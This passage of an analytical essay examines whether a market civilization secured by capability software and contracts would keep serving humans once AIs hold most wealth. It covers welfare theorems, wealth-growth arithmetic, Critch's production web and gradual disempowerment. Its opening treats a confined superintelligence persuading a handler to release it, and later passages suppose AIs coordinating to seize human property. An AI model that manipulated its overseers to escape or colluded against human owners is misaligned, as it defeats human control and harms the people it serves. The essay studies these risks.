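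An attacker may find it easier to persuade someone who holds a capability than to break the system's security. Nick Bostrom warned that a superintelligent AI confined to a secure computer might talk its handlers into releasing it. Peterson and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it implausible that people would be so gullible. This is the weakest part of their case, because the AI needs to persuade only one person who can release it. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If two people have to agree, a particular pair has a one in 10,000 chance of both giving in, but only if the same argument doesn't work on both.

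Miller and Drexler recognized in 1988 that secure software doesn't protect an object from lies. They thought that large objects would need skepticism and good information about one another's reputations, and that encapsulation would protect an object's skepticism from tampering. Similarly, a secure computer can stop an attacker from rewriting the purchasing agent, but not from deceiving it.

### The neglected risk and the physical world

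In *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems*, Miller argues that the infrastructure people use to cooperate has extremely bad security. The human effort that attacks require has limited them so far, but he thinks AI is changing that.

In 2017, Peterson and colleagues expected attackers to have, probably before AGI arrived, software that could discover new flaws in a target while attacking it. They were most concerned about the American power grid, because a cyberattack could leave several states without power for months. Anthropic has since described how its model Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in real software. At the time of publication, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

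Peterson and colleagues consider the risk neglected because most of the remedies, including capabilities, have been known since the 1960s and 1970s. But companies have built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations and don't want to start again. A security measure that makes software even 3% more expensive to run is unlikely to spread widely. A small company can also rely on attackers to prefer larger targets, and by the time it becomes one, it can afford to manage its security problems without fixing them. Peterson and colleagues expect a disaster to make this worse, because frightened companies will spend more on the methods they already know.

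Their best hope is to let secure systems grow alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes. This is already happening on a small scale, since seL4 now runs in some mass-produced electric cars and national security systems. AI can also help defenders find flaws, as Anthropic's reports to the seL4 developers show. But repairing flaws one at a time doesn't change a system's underlying design, so Miller's argument still holds for most of the world's software.

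Peterson and colleagues give the strongest reason to think formally secure software could restrain a superintelligence: the software's security "is independent of the intelligence of the attacker." If the software has been proven secure, no attacker can break it while the proof's assumptions hold. However, a more intelligent attacker may be better at finding an assumption that fails, for example because the hardware has a flaw or a person will hand over a password.

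Whoever controls the hardware can get around the software's protections. Peterson and colleagues worry that manufacturers may build secret trapdoors into their chips that no proof about software can protect against. In 1988, Drexler and Miller proposed an "opaque box," a computer that would erase its secrets if somebody tried to open it. This could keep a thief from reading a program, but the owner could still switch off the box.

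Peterson and colleagues see blockchains as another solution, because many computers check one another's work and no single owner can secretly change the result. But they estimated in 2017 that Ethereum was at least ten thousand times less efficient than a design for trustworthy hardware that was itself at least ten times as expensive as ordinary chips. A calculation that costs one cent on an ordinary chip would then cost at least $1,000 on Ethereum, far too much for most of the small trades that Miller and Drexler had in mind.

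Even perfect hardware and software would protect only what computers control. In 1988, that was nearly enough, because the property to be protected was mostly data, memory and processor time. The civilization Foresight envisions would also have to protect farms, power stations and people's bodies. Requiring a capability to open a farm's electronic gate can stop programs without one from opening it, but it can't stop someone from driving a bulldozer through the gate. That person could then harvest the crops while the land registry still listed the farmer as the owner.

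Peterson and colleagues accept that their system for preventing attacks would need secure "physical arrangements" as well as secure software. The system would also use physical force against monitors that malfunction. Capability security could help ensure that the monitors follow the agreed rules, but not that they would defeat an opponent who had built more machines.

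## Would a market civilization keep serving humans?

Even if people kept their property, everyone honored their contracts, and no program opened a file without permission, the market could still stop serving humans who had too little money to influence it. *Markets and Computation* relied on users' "market power as consumers," which would be weak if software did most of the spending.

### What the welfare theorem promises

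The best-known mathematical result in favor of markets is the *first welfare theorem*, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in its modern form in 1951. It describes a competitive equilibrium, in which prices balance supply and demand and every party buys the best combination of goods it can afford. The theorem assumes that no party is large enough to influence prices, that buyers know what they are buying, that everyone would always like a little more of something, and that parties affect one another only through trade. Under these assumptions, the equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other use of the same resources could make one party better off without making another worse off.

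The proof is short if the parties only exchange goods they already own. Suppose some other division of the goods would make the farmer better off and nobody worse off. His new goods must cost more than he could spend, or he would have bought them. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least what they could spend, or they could have bought those goods and had money left for something more. Together, the new goods would cost more than all the goods in the economy, which is impossible because they are the same goods.

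The proof takes what each party owns as given. Suppose there are 100 sacks of grain. The farmer owns one and needs five to survive the winter. An AI company owns the other 99 and turns grain into fuel. If the farmer has nothing to trade for four more sacks, he starves. That outcome is efficient, because saving him would leave the company with less fuel. If he had owned 50 sacks, he would have survived, and that outcome would also have been efficient.

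The theorem therefore supports the 1988 case for letting prices allocate resources, but it doesn't establish whom the allocation will serve. A second welfare theorem shows that, under further assumptions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing property and then letting people trade. Whether a market serves humans then depends on how much they own.

### Richer and outbid

Suppose humans own 90 units of wealth that grow 2% a year, and AIs own 10 units that grow 20% a year. After *t* years, humans own 90 × 1.02ᵗ and AIs own 10 × 1.2ᵗ. The two are equal when

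(1.2 / 1.02)ᵗ = 9, which gives *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.2 / 1.02) ≈ 13.5 years.

| Year | Humans own | AIs own | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 110 | 62 | 64% |
| 20 | 134 | 383 | 26% |
| 30 | 163 | 2,374 | 6% |

After 30 years, humans own 81% more than at the start. Their wealth has grown every year, and every trade may have been voluntary.

Whether humans can live better depends on what they want to buy. Factories can make more shoes as the economy grows, so the price of shoes need not rise, and humans who are 81% richer could buy 81% more of them. But hardly anyone can make more land. Suppose there are 1,000 plots to rent, and humans and AIs spend the same fraction of their wealth on rent. Humans rent 900 plots at the start and 64 after 30 years, because rents have risen 25-fold while human wealth has grown by 81%. Energy falls between shoes and land, because people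 and AIs can build more power stations, but each one needs a site and somewhere to release its heat. Growing food takes both land and energy, so humans could still struggle to afford it despite being richer.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that human wealth grows at 2% a year. If humans owned the plots, the rising rents would make their wealth grow much faster. They could also invest in whatever the AIs invest in. If they put in 10 of their 90 units at the start and withdrew nothing, those 10 units would also grow to 2,374, and humans would own slightly more than half of everything after 30 years. But people have to live on something. Someone who earns 20% on their investments and spends 18% is back to 2% growth, while an AI with few needs of its own can reinvest nearly everything.

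An average also doesn't show who owns the wealth. Peterson and colleagues expect an economy with AGI to grow extraordinarily fast, and cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has described an economy that doubles in weeks. If investments doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. But someone with nothing to invest would still have nothing, and Peterson and colleagues fear that much of humanity will be in that position.

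### What humans could still sell

People without capital would need to sell their work. Foresight Institute suggests that this may remain possible even if AIs are better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 pages of legal work or 100 garden plans in an hour, and a person can produce one page or one plan. The AI gives up ten pages for each plan it draws, while the person gives up only one. Both can gain if the person draws plans and trades each for, say, five pages.

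Comparative advantage ensures that there is something worth trading, but it doesn't ensure that a person can live on the proceeds. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, a page costs a tenth of a cent and a garden plan costs one cent. Nobody will then pay the person more than a cent for an hour's work, unless they value a human designer for some other reason.

Foresight Institute also suggests using new technology to strengthen the human position, so that people might become "AI-assisted super-humans" or merge with AIs. This could raise wages, but if the AI part did nearly all the work, its owner could demand nearly all the pay.

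### A market without human customers

In the 1988 design, programs that did nothing useful for people would eventually run out of money. The two parasites in the earlier example went broke because they had to pay someone outside their group for processor time. If a third member of the group had owned the processor, the money would have stayed within the group, and they could have kept running indefinitely.

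Andrew Critch described something similar on a much larger scale in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A *multipolar failure* is a disaster that many powerful actors bring about together without any one of them being the cause. In one of Critch's stories, companies start using software to recommend business decisions, then let the software make the decisions itself. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Mines, builders, utilities and robot factories eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Its members keep expanding production and gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

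Critch attributes this outcome to a process that would continue even if some participants behaved differently. If one company slows down to protect the water supply, its competitors take its business. Persuading or replacing one company therefore doesn't help much, and neither does giving its AI better goals if the company then loses to rivals.

One reply is that if people own shares in the production web's companies, the profits belong to them, and they can spend the money on food and clean water. This is a good reply to the claim that such an economy needs no human customers, but shareholders may be unable to stop the companies from doing damage. Suppose an expansion would earn a company's shareholders $10 million and cause $50 million of damage to the water supply, of which they would bear $1 million themselves. A perfectly loyal AI manager would recommend it. If every company did the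 same, all their shareholders would be worse off. The shareholders could agree to stop, but only while they still understood the companies well enough to enforce the agreement.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond companies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets its money from oil can often neglect its citizens more safely than one that depends on their taxes, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. As AIs replace people in these roles, people lose influence even if nobody seizes power. The losses can also reinforce one another. For example, voters might struggle to restrain a company that harms them if their government depends on the company's taxes and their news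 comes from its software.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a sudden breakthrough in AI or any hostile AI system. The Foresight vision relies on there being no dictator and on AIs dealing with people by consent. Both conditions could hold throughout the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, so their argument directly challenges that vision.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which capable AI becomes widely used, people lose paid work, and they can't afford basic needs. It places much of the remedy late in this path, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. That fits the welfare theorems, since people who can't earn an income need one from somewhere else.

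*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is fair to question, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, strike and obstruct data center construction, and a country in turmoil may not be able to keep building better AI.

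But an interruption would help only if it came early enough. In the wealth example, humans own most of the world for 13 years and become richer every year, so no collapse in their wealth would prompt them to act. Rents would give them some warning, rising 72% in the first ten years while human wealth rises 22%. The model doesn't cover the political question of whether people would blame the AIs for this and agree on what to do.

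### Harm to people outside the trade

The damage to the water supply is an *externality*, an effect on someone outside a trade. *Markets and Computation* lists externalities among the differences between computational and human markets. Activities inside a computer need not produce pollution or affect objects outside the trade. For example, one program can use its own memory without affecting another program's memory. A market that runs power stations and mines loses this advantage, and the first welfare theorem no longer applies to it.

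Suppose an AI company buys electricity from a power station, and the two gain $10,000 from the deal. The station's smoke does two cents of harm to each of a million people nearby, or $20,000 in total. The deal is voluntary, but it leaves the world $10,000 worse off. A tax of $20,000 on the smoke would stop the deal. The neighbors could also negotiate with the company, like the farmer whose crops suffered from an AI's heat, but hiring a lawyer would cost each of them far more than the two cents they would save.

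If everybody had an AI assistant that could negotiate at almost no cost, a claim for two cents might be worth making. Each neighbor would still have a reason to let the others pay, as with any public good, so people would probably need a legal right to clean air and a court or regulator to enforce it. That right would also protect them from being outbid. People with 6% of the world's wealth couldn't afford to pay everyone else to stop polluting, but they could refuse to sell a right they already had.

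Many of the harms that worry Kulveit and colleagues come through prices instead. When an AI translator takes a human translator's customers, the human loses income, but the customers gain at least as much from the lower price. Economists don't count this as a market failure, and the theorem still holds. An economy could therefore tax every kind of pollution correctly and be perfectly efficient while most people lost their livelihoods.

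Drexler noticed the same problem in chapter 14 of his 2019 report, where he writes that a service to one person may threaten another, for example in employment, privacy or military security. He adds that both sides may have legitimate interests, so the remedy has to be political. He also warns that AI services may interact and together behave like a dangerous agent, even if nobody designed them to. The production web would be an example. Drexler leaves the conditions for avoiding such behavior to further study.

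### Would stronger parties respect human property?

The Foresight vision depends on humans continuing to keep what they own for a very long time. Foresight Institute's *ITERATE THE GAME* starts from a forecast by Hanson that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence, because population can grow faster than wealth. If income doubled only once a century, it would increase by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and our galaxy will have only about 10⁷⁰ atoms available by then. *ITERATE THE GAME* accepts most of this, but expects "pockets" of people who choose to grow slowly and stay comfortable. It adds that even life at subsistence need not be miserable, because happy minds probably do knowledge work at least as well as suffering ones. This may be true of minds that can be redesigned, but it doesn't help a human who can't afford food. Humans would need to be in one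 of the comfortable pockets, surrounded by faster-growing neighbors who could use their land.

Hanson gave a reason for optimism in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared humans to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they most need residents who obey the law and respect property. He argued that if AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings without sharing the AIs' values.

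The numbers in the wealth example partly support him. In year 30, seizing everything humans own would make the AIs about 7% richer. But they would end up poorer if the seizure made them doubt that their own property was safe, and the resulting disputes and precautions cost them more than they gained.

The counterargument is that AIs could coordinate to take human property while still respecting one another's. The United States did something similar in the nineteenth century, when its courts enforced contracts among settlers while its government drove Native nations from land it had recognized as theirs by treaty. Settlers still trusted their own deeds because everyone understood that the exception applied to Native nations. The difference between humans and AIs could be just as clear.

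Whether this would work depends on what the weaker AIs expect. Suppose three groups of AIs hold 36%, 32% and 27% of the world's power, and humans hold 5%. Together, the AIs could easily take everything humans have. But the third group would then be the weakest, and the other two might turn on it next. If it sides with the humans for that reason, the first two groups would have to fight a damaging war against opponents with 32% of the power instead of 5%.

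The protection disappears if the first two groups can prove that they will target no one else after the humans. They might do this through the kind of verifiable commitment that Foresight Institute expects AIs to make. Better contracts, which make ordinary trade safer, could therefore weaken Hanson's argument.

People could also lose their property without anyone breaking a rule. Foresight Institute says consent has become non-negotiable over people's bodies. Beyond that, it says, parties have to negotiate what counts as voluntary, including who owns resources in space. It also expects future intelligences to design their own arrangements. If most participants were AIs, they might decide, for example, that land left idle for ten years belongs to whoever can use it. Human owners could lose nearly everything under such a rule, even if the AIs applied it to everyone.

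Foresight Institute's main answer is to make the original arrangements so good that future participants would rather keep them than risk overthrowing them. This gives AIs a reason to respect the system as a whole, but not every part of it. If AIs could remove the protection for human property and keep the rest, that protection would last only if they thought removing it was too risky or wrong.

### Human authority and defense

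Drexler relies less on the goodwill of AIs, because he expects people to remain in charge. In chapter 27 of his report, he concedes that competition will push people to hand over decisions that depend on speed, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. He thinks strategy is different, because it takes longer and quality matters more than speed. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop, although it includes plans for an almost immediate response to an attack. People could approve a strategy in advance and let machines carry out the urgent parts. In an emergency, a leader could choose by instinct from a list of excellent options.

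Drexler concludes that senior decision-makers will keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged," perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trust them. This is plausible for heads of government and company founders, but Drexler is describing who makes the final decision, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about what influences it. A president who chooses among three plans from an AI adviser has kept her authority, but the adviser has already ruled out every other plan. If her budget depends on AI companies, all three plans may also suit those companies. Even if leaders kept full control, most people would depend on those leaders' willingness to share it.

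Chapter 32 explains how humans might live safely alongside AIs that don't share their values. Before such AIs exist, people would use advanced AI services to prepare a defense. Some services would invent attacks and others would try to stop them, in simulations that favor the attacker. People would then deploy defenses with far more resources than the simulations suggest they need. The system would then monitor what potentially hostile parties could physically do and intervene to forestall threats.

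Drexler thinks a well-prepared world could withstand a superintelligent AI, because such an AI has an overwhelming advantage only if nobody else has similar abilities. His plan would make Hanson's argument less important, because an attack on human property would probably fail even if the AIs could agree to attempt it. Drexler hopes that humans and any AIs that count as persons could then coexist under laws that restrict both as little as possible.

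He calls the plan an abstract sketch and leaves open how powerful countries would come to agree on it. The defenses would also have to be in place while humans were still rich. In the wealth example, humans can at first outspend the AIs on defense by nine to one, but after 30 years the AIs can outspend the humans by almost fifteen to one. The defenses would need a source of income that didn't shrink with the human share of wealth, such as a tax on everyone they protect. They would protect humans only from force, so a farmer who couldn't pay a 25-fold increase in rent would still have to leave his land.

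### A share of space for everyone

Peterson and colleagues propose giving people something to live on through an "Inheritance Day," an idea from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. On a chosen day, every living human would receive an equal share of all unowned resources in space. People could trade their shares, but there would be no second distribution, and parents would provide for later generations from their own shares.

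Peterson and colleagues prefer this to redistributing existing wealth because they expect less opposition when nobody has to give anything up. They also prefer it to homesteading, in which whoever first occupies land owns it. If a site is worth $10 million and ten companies each spend $1 million racing to reach it, the race uses up everything the site is worth. Space is so large that even a small part might be enough. They quote the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn's estimate that a single galaxy would give each person alive 50 star systems.

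An equal share is hard to define, since a star system near Earth may be worth far more than one in another galaxy. Two people can divide something fairly by having one cut and the other choose, but no practical method exists yet for billions of people with different tastes. Peterson and colleagues suggest learning from Poland's privatization after communism, when 27 million people received vouchers in competing investment funds. They also suggest holding most of each person's share in trust and releasing it gradually, since few people have experience managing such wealth.

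The proposal addresses the need for humans to have purchasing power. If AIs had to rent the resources they expanded into, human owners would gain from that growth without having to match it. If rent came to a tenth of all income, for example, the owners would receive a tenth of the economy's income however large it became.

Timing is a serious problem, because people may lose their wages long before anyone can use a distant star. They could sell their shares in advance, but when other investments return 20% a year, a claim that will be worth $1 million in 50 years is worth only about $110 today. Someone who needed groceries might sell anyway. The trust would prevent most such sales, but its beneficiaries would still need money to live on. Peterson and colleagues note that governments could combine Inheritance Day with a basic income, and for the first few decades the basic income would probably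 matter more.

The shares are also valuable only to the extent that AIs respect them. An AI would probably be the first to reach most of these stars, far from any court and from the stars' human owners. Drexler made the original proposal conditional on defenses against theft, and those defenses would have to extend as far as the property.

Peterson and colleagues would give the shares of space only to humans, although they want AIs to join civilization as parties whose consent matters. Claiming more of space would make humans' income more secure if the AIs accepted the arrangement, but it would also give the AIs more to gain by rejecting it.
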